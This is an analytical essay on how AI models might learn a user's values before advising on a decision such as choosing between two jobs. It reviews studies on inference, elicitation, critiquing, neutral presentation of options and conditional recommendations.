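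*Each to His Own* (Knijnenburg, Reijmer and Willemsen, 2011) compared asking, inferring and a mixture of both in an online experiment with a system that recommended ways to save energy. The system had five versions, in which users saw a list of the most popular measures, sorted the measures by attribute, set the importance of each attribute themselves, left the system to infer it from their behaviour, or used a hybrid of the last two. Most users, especially experts, were most satisfied with the hybrid, while novices seemed to benefit more from the list of popular measures. Experts may like the hybrid because they can tell when the system has misjudged them and know which setting to change. The experiment measured how users felt about the system and their choices, so it can't establish that the hybrid led anyone to a better decision.

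### Stereotypes, privacy and regret

An assistant that knows little about a person may treat them as a typical member of a group. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents and compared the answers the models predicted with the real ones. The predictions varied less than the real answers and were systematically wrong for particular combinations of characteristics.

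A stereotype can be hard to tell apart from a reasonable inference. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues took requests for financial advice that didn't mention the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman." GPT-5.2 recommended putting about half a percentage point less into risky assets when the writer was labeled a woman. This accounted for roughly a third of the gender difference in the advice, and the rest arose because men and women wrote different requests. The paper doesn't settle whether the model was making a fair guess about risk tolerance or repeating a bias in its training data. Either way, the adjustment is wrong for a woman who is comfortable with risk, and asking her about her risk tolerance could have prevented it.

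Defenders of inference can answer that group membership should only be a starting point. In three of the seven datasets that Arcanjo and colleagues used, a system with an uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after seeing a single choice. If one choice is that informative, an assistant can soon stop relying on what similar people want. This is a good answer for films or train tickets, which people choose often, but a weaker one for careers.

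Learning from individuals instead of groups takes more data about each person, which raises privacy concerns. To test their system, Zhao and colleagues recorded 12 people's computer use for at least four days. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard value profiles as sensitive personal data and think a system should need informed, revocable consent whether it asks for the values or infers them. They also warn that a profile that helps an assistant tailor its advice could help someone else write messages to manipulate the user. The design in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* adapts to the user on their own device, which can limit who else sees the data. But the assistant may still infer things the user would rather it didn't, and users can't refuse an inference they don't know about the way they can refuse to answer a question.

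The parent can't correct a hidden guess either. If an assistant infers from a mortgage application that money is the parent's priority, the parent sees only a recommendation to take the better-paid job, and may disagree with it without realising that it depends on a mistake about them. The obvious remedy is to show the guess and the evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues' system would make this fairly easy, because it links each conclusion about a user to the observations behind it. An assistant that says "I'm assuming the mortgage makes income your priority" and waits for a reply has more or less asked a question, though the user can ignore it if the guess is right.

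Regret is a harder problem, because an inference can match what someone did and still be wrong about what they want. The tests in *Agentic-Priors* counted a prediction as correct if it matched the person's choice, whether or not the choice was good for them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a student who has ChatGPT do their homework although they want to master the subject. A system that learned only from this behaviour would offer to do the next assignment too. Similarly, ten years of working late could look like evidence that someone doesn't mind it.

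Zhao and colleagues infer the motives behind the behaviour. Their system first records plain observations, then has a language model group those that recur or conflict and suggest a motive for each group. It repeats the process on the motives to find broader ones. The same observation can belong to several groups. For example, juggling administrative tasks may be a sign of taking on too much when grouped with volunteering for more of them, or a way of putting off important work when grouped with leaving that work unfinished.

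On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave these conclusions 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for those of an earlier system. In the study of 12 people, actions based on the new conclusions met participants' underlying needs better and were just as useful in the short term. But the new conclusions scored lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). A wrong theory about someone's motives could do more harm than a wrong guess about their taste, because it would affect advice on many subjects. Zhao and colleagues themselves cite evidence that asking works well when a system can't reliably infer what a user prefers.

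### What fills the gap when the assistant knows little

Choukhmane and colleagues studied what an assistant bases its financial recommendations on when it has to infer from a short message. They had about 950 American adults write requests for advice on spending and investing. The participants' descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only a third mentioned a dollar amount. The researchers then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22.

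The model relied heavily on rules of thumb. About 31% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%, and most of its advice to retired people followed the popular rule of withdrawing no more than 4% of savings a year. About 83% of its answers covered keeping money within easy reach, usually in an emergency fund, though only 6% of people had raised the subject. Still, the advice would have brought most people closer to what economic theory recommends, with more savings and more diversified investments.

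Advice about saving implies a view of how much the present matters compared with the future. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated that the model's recommendations would suit someone who gives next year's spending about 4% more weight than this year's, whereas economists normally assume that people give it less. When the researchers replaced the short requests with a structured prompt containing full financial details and assumptions about the economy, the extra weight on the future disappeared, and the share of round-number saving rates fell by half. The structured prompt asked for professional advice but didn't include the person's values. Missing facts can therefore make a model seem to hold values that it would not otherwise apply.

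Models may also favour whatever is already in place. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of 11 models and nearly 55,000 prompts on climate-related decisions. The clearest results came from policy dilemmas put to six of the chatbots. In one, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when it was already policy. Across all the dilemmas, the chatbots approved 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones, although the trade-offs were identical. Differences between chatbots explained only about 6% of the variation.

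The researchers found no strong sign of this bias in advice on recipes or home heating, so it may not extend to every personal decision. But PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that it has appeared in moral advice, where models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing and also favoured the answer "no", so rewording a question could change the advice. If the parent already had the 50-hour job, a similar bias could lead an assistant to recommend staying, whatever the parent thought of the hours. Seth Wynes, who worked on the Waterloo study, suggests that users ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

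A model's own opinion can also stand in for values the user hasn't stated. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, including whether a small team should build its software with one technology or another. Each model had to pick a side, then advise a user who was facing the decision and leaning one way. All six could argue either side almost equally well when asked to, but they differed widely in how far their advice followed their own opinion or the user's. Two people with the same values could therefore get opposite recommendations about the same two jobs because they use different assistants, and each could mistake the recommendation for a judgement about what suits them.

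## The case for showing options or a draft recommendation first

Asking people about their values requires them to put those values into words, while inferring the values requires the assistant to guess. Supporters of a third approach would show the person options or a draft recommendation and learn from the reaction, because people recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. Someone who struggles to say how much free time matters to them may know at once how they feel about getting home at eight every night.

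The assistant could show several examples or a single draft recommendation. Both give the person something to react to, but nearly all the evidence concerns sets of examples. Someone choosing a job, for instance, would learn more about how jobs can differ from seeing several than from a single recommendation, which mainly shows them what the assistant thinks.

### Recognition and recall

Interface designers have long favoured recognition over recall: showing people their options so that they don't have to think of them. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, applied this idea to writing with a language model. Their system generates 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways the model's internal activity differs between them, and turns each into a slider with a label such as "formality" or "urgency". Sixteen people revised short texts with the sliders and, separately, by typing instructions.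 They said what they intended to change before they saw the sliders.

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes. One person, who wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, liked a slider labelled "dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it." The sliders also took less mental effort than typing (a median rating of 2 out of 7, against 5) and less time (an average of 3.2 minutes per task, against 5.7). But people felt equally successful with both methods and split eight to eight on which they would rather use for their own writing. Some of those who preferred typing liked being free to explain exactly what they wanted.

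The sliders may have created wishes rather than uncovered existing ones. Someone may begin to want dissonance only after seeing a slider for it, which would make it a constructed preference. The study also compared the sliders with typed instructions, not with a model that asked questions. In a small follow-up, eight other people judged the slider labels and labels that an ordinary chatbot had proposed for the same texts. They found similar shares useful (81% of the sliders' labels and 84% of the chatbot's), but the sliders' labels were more often both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%).

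An assistant might therefore get much of the benefit just by naming things that could matter. For the two job offers, it could draft several recommendations privately and show the person where the drafts differ, for instance in the weight given to savings or promotion.

### How critiquing works

Critiquing is the most developed form of this approach. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011) argue in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* that people who don't know what is available give misleading answers to abstract questions. In their example, a student wants unfurnished housing, and the system asks whether she would like a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't mind, but says "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The system then favours apartments over the unfurnished studio that would have suited her best.

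Her answer is what Keeney calls a means objective, something a person asks for because they believe it will bring what they really want. An assistant could cause the same mistake by asking the parent with two job offers whether they prefer large or small firms. If the parent wants predictable hours and assumes small firms are more relaxed, they may say "small" and get worse advice than if they had said nothing.

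People also find it hard to put numbers on their preferences. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) point out in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* that few people could say they like 30 days of holiday 2.5 times as much as 28. They cite research in which people were less accepting of a system that made them state trade-offs between attributes, though those people didn't necessarily make worse decisions.

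These objections apply more to questions about attributes and weights than to questions about values. For example, a parent can describe a good day without knowing anything about the job market.

A critiquing system learns from a person's objections to what it shows, so the person doesn't have to answer any particular question. In *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*, Pu, Viappiani and Faltings describe the resulting preferences as "volunteered, not elicited". People mention only the preferences they actually have, and can put in more effort when the decision matters more.

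Suppose the parent has told the assistant only that they want to earn more. The assistant shows them the job that pays $90,000 for 50 hours a week, and they object to the hours. If the assistant is the simplest critiquing system, it then shows them a similar job with shorter hours, the one that pays $72,000 for 36 hours. The parent says the pay is too low, and the assistant goes back to the first job because it keeps no record of earlier objections. Viappiani and colleagues describe a similar loop in a search for student housing, where the student never reaches the studio.

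A system that adds each objection to a list of preferences can avoid the loop. It has now recorded two preferences, more pay and fewer hours, and neither job is better on both. It could ask the parent to choose between them, or show a third option, such as asking the better-paying firm for a four-day week. At four-fifths of the pay and hours, that job would pay $72,000 for 40 hours a week. It looks worse than the 36-hour job, because it pays the same for more work. The parent, however, says they would love to have a whole weekday with their daughter. They hadn't mentioned this before, and neither of the original offers would have prompted them to.

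### Suggestions that bring out unstated preferences

Suggesting the four-day week follows what Viappiani and colleagues call the look-ahead principle. A good suggestion has a good chance of becoming the best option if the person states one more preference, even though it isn't the best on the preferences they have stated so far.

The principle relies on dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. The 36-hour job dominates the four-day week on pay and hours. A new preference can stop the four-day week from being dominated only if, on that preference, it beats every option that dominates it and is no worse than any option that ties with it. A preference for a free weekday meets both conditions.

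The simplest way to choose suggestions is to assume that a new preference has the same independent chance, *p*, of overturning each case of dominance. If *n* options dominate a suggestion, the chance of overturning all *n* cases is *p* to the power *n*. With *p* at 30%, this is 30% if one option dominates the suggestion, but under 3% if three do. The system therefore suggests options that few others dominate. A more refined method also accounts for how much the options differ on attributes the person hasn't mentioned. It did best in simulations, so the researchers used it in their study with real people.

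Suggestions chosen only for being different don't work as well. Pu and colleagues give the example of a traveller who has asked for the cheapest flight but would also like to leave from the small airport near home. The flight least like the cheapest ones leaves from that airport, but it costs more than twice as much as another flight from there and lands later. A traveller who sees only the expensive flight will probably dismiss it without learning that the local airport has an affordable one.

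Viappiani and colleagues tested suggestions with 40 students looking for housing. One version of their search tool showed the six listings that best matched the student's stated preferences, and the other showed the three best matches plus three suggestions. After using both versions, the students went through all 100 listings and picked the one they liked best. The researchers counted an earlier choice as accurate if it matched this final pick. This standard is useful for a decision with no correct answer because it compares each student's choice only with that student's own final pick.

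Half the students used the plain version first, and 45% of them found their favourite. When they then used the version with suggestions, 80% did. The other half used the versions in the opposite order, and 72% found their favourite with suggestions, then 67% without, which suggests that the first group's improvement didn't come only from having a second attempt. Students also stated more preferences when they saw suggestions, an average of 5.8 compared with 4.8.

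The homes participants chose with suggestions cost about 7% more. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of satisfaction, since people pay more for what they like better. But a shop could use the same technique to sell people features they had been happy without, and an assistant that keeps mentioning attractive extras may have a similar effect.

In *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (2006), the same group found that people who critiqued examples put in only slightly more effort than people who first filled in a form about their preferences, but made accurate choices almost three times as often. This is strong evidence against forms, but a language-model assistant, unlike a form, can ask follow-up questions and explain what it means.

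Viappiani and colleagues recommend critiquing for people who don't know the field well and are making a low or medium financial commitment. They expect careful questioning to do better for very important decisions where people understand their preferences. The parent's choice between two jobs is very important, but they may not understand their preferences well, so this advice doesn't settle which method to use.

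### Preferences that grow during a conversation

Saracay and colleagues formalize the idea that people learn what they want in a user model called COPREF. The options have a set of features, *F*, such as the salary, hours and office layout of a job. At each turn *t* of the conversation, the user's preference state, *S*_t, is the subset of features on which they have formed a preference so far. An expert user would have preferences on every feature from the beginning, but a COPREF user starts with only a few and can form more each time the assistant replies.

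Saracay and colleagues take the names of their three feature types from the economics of information. A question can reveal a user's preferences about *search* features, but not about *experience* features, which require examples, or *credence* features, which require an explanation. Examples and explanations can also reveal preferences about search features.

In the job decision, the parent might start with a preference only about salary and add one about hours when the assistant asks. But questions alone would never lead them to add preferences about the open-plan office (an experience feature) or the share options (a credence feature).

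To test the model, Saracay and colleagues had 25 participants imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features, including price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

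Gender was the only feature of the same type for everyone. An assistant can't rely on one list of features that need explaining, because a question one person answers easily may mean nothing to another.

The percentages probably overstate how much the help achieved. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, without checking whether the person still held it later. They also had no comparison group that was asked the same question twice without help, so some people may have answered the second time only because they were asked again. Most participants were young, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth.

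The study also concerns product features, not values. Someone who can't say which neckline they prefer may still know that they want something warm that will last for years. The parent may need help forming a view about share options but already know that their daughter matters more to them than a promotion. The evidence from sweaters, housing and writing style therefore supports showing examples before asking about features more strongly than it supports showing them before asking about values.

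### A test with simulated shoppers

Saracay and colleagues used COPREF to build COSHOP, a benchmark in which an assistant helps users choose clothes, films or books. A language model plays 100 users in each category. Each user has a hidden target item, either the last item a real customer bought or the last one they rated highly. The assistant can search the catalogue and has up to five turns to talk to the user. It may ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items before recommending five. The user then picks one of the five based on the preferences they have formed by that point, and the assistant succeeds only if the user picks the target.

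When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all of a user's preferences at the start, it found the target 94.3% of the time on average. When it had to help users form their preferences, the success rate fell to 27.6%. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any category. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions could bring out every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. Stronger models have appeared since, so the causes of failure are more informative than the scores.

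One cause was that no model explained technical features without being asked, so users never formed preferences about them. The models did show examples, but often described only the features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 Mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The models also wasted many questions. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly. The researchers gave two models users' purchase or rating histories to infer preferences from, but this did not improve their results.

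COSHOP can't show that real people benefit from seeing examples first, because this is one of its assumptions. In the simulation, a question can't bring out a preference about an experience feature, so an assistant that only asks is bound to miss some. Any preference that an example or explanation does bring out matches the simulated user's hidden target, however one-sided the example or explanation is, and the user never forgets or changes it. The benchmark therefore includes the main benefit of showing options first but leaves out the main risk, that the first options a person sees will distort what they come to want.

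A real parent choosing a job has no hidden target either. If the assistant describes the 50-hour job in glowing terms, the parent may come to care more about prestige than they otherwise would have, and nobody could detect the mistake by comparing the parent's choice with a stored answer.

### Questions early, examples later

*When and How to Ask* (Xia, Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that the better kind of question depends on how far a conversation has progressed. In the study, 328 people read preset conversations with a recommender system. At each stage, they chose whether they would prefer a question about attributes, such as the kind of film the user enjoys, or one about particular items, such as which of two films the user would rather watch. Most people preferred questions about attributes while the user's wishes were vague. As the wishes grew more specific, questions about items became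 more popular and eventually overtook questions about attributes. Only 21% thought that questions about attributes would be enough in every situation, and only 25% thought that questions about items would be.

The researchers also had annotators label 2,063 points in real conversations about films where the recommender needed to learn more about the user's preferences. The annotators chose questions about items alone 29% of the time, questions about attributes alone 24% of the time, and a mixture of the two 47% of the time. They agreed only moderately about which kind to use, and much less about whether the recommender needed to ask anything.

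This seems to contradict the case for showing examples to people who don't yet know what they want, but COPREF suggests a possible explanation. Early in a conversation, people still have simple preferences to report, and asking is the quickest way to collect them. After that, the remaining preferences are mostly ones people can't form until they see examples.

The critiquing studies fit this account better than the researchers' argument against questions might suggest. In an online trial of Viappiani and colleagues' housing tool, people chose which preferences to state, and they stated more than two on average before seeing any listings. The same researchers describe an earlier sales assistant that narrowed the range with questions and then proposed three contrasting items, which was more efficient than either method alone.

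Xia and colleagues measured which replies people liked, not whether those replies led to better choices. Job offers also differ from films, because an assistant has to narrow down thousands of films before it can show a useful handful, while the parent has only two offers to compare. This suggests the assistant could start discussing the jobs almost immediately, though asking about the parent's values might still help it decide which differences to point out.

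### Several examples or one verdict

A single draft recommendation has some of the advantages of an example. It gives the parent something specific to disagree with. If it includes reasons, the parent can also correct a false assumption, such as that the mortgage makes income their priority. Responding to a draft also takes very little effort.

But a draft is a poor way to discover preferences the parent hasn't thought of. Pu and colleagues found that people were unlikely to consider more attributes after seeing only the options that best matched what they had already said. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a cheap laptop and sees several that all weigh about three kilograms. The person may never think to ask for a lighter one, because nothing shows that lighter ones exist. Viappiani and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. If several good matches can have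 this effect, a single recommendation probably can too, and it also comes with the assistant's endorsement.

COSHOP gives another reason to show several options. When simulated users had complete descriptions of the five recommended items and had formed all their preferences, they picked the target more often than the assistant had ranked it first. This is partly due to the design, since the users' preferences came from the target. Still, if an assistant shows only its first choice, a well-informed person has no chance to spot a better one further down the list.

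Showing the parent the same two jobs again adds little, however, because they have already read both offers. To get the benefits of critiquing, the assistant has to add an option that makes a new difference visible, as the four-day week did. It can still take a position. For example, it could lean towards the $90,000 job, explain that this assumes an hour of free time is worth less than $26 to the parent, and describe the four-day week as an alternative. The parent then has an assumption to reject and another option to consider. If the assistant offers only the verdict and the parent says "that sounds right", it can't tell whether they agree or have just stopped considering alternatives.

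## The case for setting out options without recommending

An options-only assistant gives the parent no recommendation to agree with. Defenders of this design start from the view that the adviser supplies the facts and the person decides what those facts are worth. Someone who knows the labour market well can tell the parent what each job is likely to pay in five years, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to say whether an evening with a two-year-old is worth $26 an hour. Emanuel and Emanuel, in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, quote the physician David Eddy, who thinks doctors should ideally stay out of such value judgments: "What matters is what Mrs. Smith thinks."

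This alone wouldn't rule out giving an opinion, because the parent could ignore it. But people seem to find that hard. In one experiment from *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020), 806 people imagined choosing between two medical procedures or two investments. About 92% of those who heard a recommendation followed it. In the medical scenario, the researchers picked the recommended procedure at random, so only about half would have agreed with it if it had no influence. A parent with two real job offers would probably be harder to sway, because the choice in the experiment was imaginary and people knew little about either procedure beyond what the doctor told them.

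### Four kinds of doctor

Emanuel and Emanuel describe four models of how a doctor can treat a patient's values. They present the models as ideal types, so a real doctor may move between them.

| Model | Assumption about the patient's values | What the doctor does | Closest assistant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and the same as the doctor's | Decides what is best and gives information that encourages the patient to agree | Recommending without asking |
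| Informative | Clear, fixed and known to the patient | Supplies the facts and carries out the patient's choice | Options-only |
| Interpretive | Unclear or conflicting | Helps the patient work them out and suggests what fits | Asking first or draft-first |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argues for the values the doctor thinks worthier and recommends accordingly | None of the four |

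Like a paternalistic doctor, an assistant that infers the user's values leaves the user out of the discussion. But the assistant tries to serve the user's own values, while the doctor assumes that everyone wants much the same thing.

To compare the models, Emanuel and Emanuel imagine a 43-year-old woman with early breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work. All four doctors know that the benefit of chemotherapy is uncertain in her case. The paternalistic doctor tells her that a few months of hardship are worth the chance of extra years. The interpretive doctor talks to her about her life, suggests that she has too much else to deal with for chemotherapy, and asks, "Do I understand you?" The deliberative doctor urges her to join a trial of chemotherapy, partly because it would help future patients. The informative doctor gives her the figures, mentions the trial and offers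 more information.

Three doctors with the same evidence give the patient three different answers about chemotherapy, and much of the difference comes from values. This looks like a good argument for the informative doctor, the only one who doesn't favour an option. Emanuel and Emanuel also warn that interpretive doctors who are short of time may impose their own values while believing they are describing the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient may accept those values too easily.

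They still reject the informative model as an ideal, mainly because it assumes that patients already know what they want. In another of their examples, a 65-year-old woman has decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returns. It returns a few months before her first grandchild is due, and she is torn between living to see the baby and avoiding the treatment. She already has the facts, so a doctor who only supplies facts can't help her much.

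Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, but it would be harder to justify for an AI assistant than for a doctor. One of their arguments is that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who does few tests. Users are less likely to know what values an assistant favours, so they are less able to choose one on that basis. Emanuel and Emanuel accept the informative model for one-off encounters, such as a visit to a walk-in centre, where the doctor can't get to know the patient. A first conversation with an assistant is similar, though this justification is weaker for an assistant that remembers months of conversations. Developers may be able to choose which model an assistant follows, since *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* describes attempts to make GPT-4 imitate all four.

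### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a more active version of the options-only design. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what you should do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller thinks most decision software behaves like Bluster and should behave more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

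Suppose the parent says they are leaning towards the better-paid job. An evaluative assistant would point out that it pays $18,000 more and has better prospects, but takes 700 more hours a year. If the parent then asked about the 36-hour job, the assistant would go through the evidence for and against that one too, and explain what they would give up by choosing either. It could also shorten a long list of jobs, but it wouldn't say which was best.

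Miller argues that a tool that only defends its own recommendation is little use to someone who disagrees with it. It can also make people fixate on its answer. He thinks Prudence's method is closer to how people make decisions, which is to think of a likely answer, look for evidence, and consider another if the first fails. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable for the result and has time to explore. Choosing a job fits this description well. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that the approach takes more mental effort, so people may prefer a simple recommendation.

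The experimental evidence is promising, but it comes from tasks with correct answers, unlike the choice between the two jobs. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a system that gave people evidence for and against each possible answer. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a system that recommended an answer, and they relied on it less. They were also slightly more likely to reject help that would have been right.

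The difference matters because a symptom makes a diagnosis more or less likely whatever the patient values, whereas a fact about a job can count for or against it depending on what the parent values. If the better-paid job involves a week of travel every month, the assistant has to ask how the parent feels about travelling, guess, or leave the fact unsorted. So even Prudence needs to know something about the parent's values.

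### Commenting on the user's own reasoning

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a Bluster with something like a Prudence. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform. They invested for a fictional, rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio to hold for about ten years. After a first round without help, they revised the portfolio twice, once with each assistant, in random order.

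One assistant, RecommendAI, had a button that people could press to get suggestions of funds to add or remove. The other, ExtendAI, asked people to write down the trades they planned and their reasons, then inserted its own comments into the text. It pointed out possible gaps in their reasoning but had instructions not to recommend specific funds. Both assistants used GPT-4o.

Participants' portfolios became slightly more diversified with ExtendAI than with RecommendAI. They added an average of 3.0 countries with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI. ExtendAI also led them to spread their money more evenly across countries, but slightly less evenly across industries. More participants said they gained new insights from RecommendAI (67%) than from ExtendAI (52%). RecommendAI also took about half the time (8.6 minutes against 17.5) and somewhat less mental effort. Eleven people preferred RecommendAI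 and ten preferred ExtendAI. One of the participants who disliked getting recommendations said of RecommendAI, "It doesn't know my current state of mind." Another participant couldn't see what to do with ExtendAI's comments.

With RecommendAI, 86% of participants felt confident in their decisions before they learned how the investments had performed, but only 43% were satisfied afterwards. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67%. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the risks better with ExtendAI, or may have felt less responsible for RecommendAI's choices and blamed it when they lost money.

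The study is too small to show much. If one person had changed their mind, the majority would have preferred the other assistant. The difference of 0.7 countries is small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 5.9 and 4.2), and the researchers did no significance tests. They recruited most participants through their own networks and invented the future prices that determined how satisfied people were. People using ExtendAI went without a recommendation, but they also had to write out their reasoning, and the writing alone might explain any benefit. The researchers also specified the fictional investor's goals, so participants didn't have to work out what they themselves wanted, which is the hardest part of the parent's decision.

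An AI may also be able to both recommend an option and support the person's own reasoning. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes a study of airline pilots who had to divert to another airport. One system recommended an airport, while another kept an updated table of nearby airports and highlighted possible problems. Pilots accepted the table more readily than the recommendation and were less likely to over-rely on it, but they decided faster only when they had both. The researchers think the table saved pilots from checking the recommendation separately. The parent doesn't need to decide quickly, but they too could check a recommendation more easily if they had already gone through the facts behind it.

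### Whether a list of options can be neutral

A description of the options isn't neutral just because it leaves out a recommendation, since the assistant still has to decide which options to include, which to put first and how to word them. Emanuel and Emanuel's paternalistic doctor selects information that will encourage the patient to agree. An assistant can have the same effect without intending to. The parent may never consider a four-day week if the assistant leaves it out, and may stop reading if the assistant lists every variation on the two jobs.

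*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested how wording affected 529 people choosing an instant coffee or a hotel. People first stated and ranked their preferences, such as a dark roast or a swimming pool. The system then showed them, in random order, four items that matched their most important preferences equally well. Two had an environmental credential, such as recyclable packaging or a green certificate. A language model wrote a short explanation for every item, and the researchers varied what these explanations said about the credential.

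When the explanations didn't mention the environment, 51% of people chose one of the greener items, about what chance would produce. Only naming the environmental credential didn't change the share significantly (54%). The share rose to 69% when the explanations described the credential's benefits, for instance "helping preserve the planet for generations to come", and to 67% when they included a claim that many other customers had chosen the item because of the credential. For this last version, the model had to describe what other customers had done, but its instructions included no data about them, so the version raises a question of honesty as well as neutrality.

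People in all four groups were equally satisfied with their choices, and the two persuasive versions of the assistant made choosing feel easier. A developer who measured only satisfaction would therefore not notice that the assistant was steering people.

The effect may be weaker in the parent's case, because the four items in the study were equally good matches and the researchers hid brands and prices, leaving people little else to base their choice on. Simply naming the credential in plain wording hardly changed what people chose, even though the greener items also carried a badge, which is encouraging for the options-only design. An assistant can't remove all influence, but it can say "36 hours a week" instead of "a job that gives you your evenings back".

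A passing remark can shift people's preferences too. *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* (Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 684 people, about half of them patients, watched a video of a doctor describing two treatments. In some versions, assigned at random, the doctor added that he had very good experiences with one of them. On a scale from 0 (strongly preferring that treatment) to 10 (strongly preferring the other), the average preference was 4.7 with the remark and 5.3 without it.

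The effect was small, and people were only imagining being the patient. But the remark influenced them regardless of how much they said a doctor's preference would affect their choice, and it didn't make them feel they had less say in the decision. Users may therefore not notice when an assistant's description favours one option. In other versions, the doctor said that the choice depended on what was important to the patient, which made people feel they had slightly more say. An assistant could easily say this too, though it wouldn't cancel out a slanted description.

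### How people judge advisers who won't recommend

People often ask for advice because they want to be told what to do. In the video study, 88% of participants said that a doctor's preference would influence them at least to some extent, and 81% said they would appreciate this. An adviser who declines to recommend to protect people's autonomy may be giving them something they didn't ask for.

Kassirer and colleagues ran six experiments with 3,867 people. In the first, people imagined asking a doctor which of two procedures to have. The doctor either recommended one or said that the choice was up to the patient. On a seven-point scale, people rated the doctor who recommended as more helpful (4.58 against 4.04) and more competent (5.08 against 4.68). They rated both doctors as equally ethical. When people in another experiment compared both kinds of doctor, 67.5% chose the one who recommended.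 Miller got the opposite result when he asked the audience at a talk which of his two friends they preferred. Only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But Miller had described Bluster as someone who gives an opinion even when unsure, and people who attend a talk on decision software aren't typical of people who need advice.

Kassirer and colleagues think people assume an adviser who won't recommend either doesn't know the answer or is keeping it from them. People also preferred a recommendation from financial advisers, and even when they hadn't asked what to do. In a workplace scenario, people found a colleague who declined to recommend less helpful, but no less competent.

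People rate advisers as less helpful when they don't recommend an option, but advisers can make up for much of the difference by giving more guidance. In one experiment, some advisers went through similar cases and described what other people had chosen. Without this guidance, people rated advisers 4.31 for helpfulness if they left the choice open and 5.07 if they made a recommendation. With it, the ratings were 5.25 and 5.63. Advisers who gave guidance but no recommendation scored slightly higher than those who made a recommendation without guidance.

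The last experiment used a real choice between two raffles, and recommending made no difference overall. People who found the choice difficult preferred the expert who recommended, while those who found it easy didn't, and sometimes preferred the expert who left the decision to them.

Zhang and Reicherts found in two studies that people were much more likely to over-rely on an AI's recommendations when decisions were difficult, because they couldn't judge the advice well. So the parent may want a recommendation most when they are least able to tell whether it suits them.

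The experiments on advisers mostly measured what people thought of the adviser, so they can't show that a recommendation led to a better choice. People may also react differently to an AI assistant than to a human expert. But the argument from autonomy can also count against withholding a recommendation. A parent who says "just tell me which one you'd take" has chosen how to decide, and an assistant that refuses is overruling that choice.

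### Conditional recommendations

An assistant can compromise by making its recommendation conditional: "If time matters more to you than money, take the second job." To do this well, it has to identify the value that the decision depends on and find the point where its recommendation would change. For the two jobs, that point is $26 an hour. The assistant recommends the 36-hour job if the parent values an hour of free time at more than that, and the $90,000 job if they value it at less. The parent only has to decide whether an hour is worth more or less than $26, not exactly how much.

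This keeps the division of labour that defenders of the options-only design want. The assistant says which job serves a given priority, a claim it can support with facts, and the parent decides whether they have that priority. Emanuel and Emanuel's interpretive doctor similarly describes what the patient seems to want, explains which treatment would follow from it, and checks whether the description is right.

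The wording of the condition can still influence the parent's choice. "If you want to be there for your daughter" and "if you want to give your daughter a secure future" describe the same two jobs, but each makes a different job sound like the loving choice. Conditions also multiply quickly. If the decision depends on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the parent minds travelling, wants a promotion and can live on the lower salary, there are eight possible combinations, and the assistant again has to select which ones to mention.

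A conditional recommendation helps least when people don't know which condition applies to them. Telling the woman with leukaemia to have chemotherapy if seeing her grandchild matters more to her than avoiding the treatment would only restate her dilemma. None of Kassirer and colleagues' experiments tested a conditional recommendation directly. The closest was the extra guidance about similar cases, and people who received that guidance still found the adviser more helpful when it came with a recommendation.

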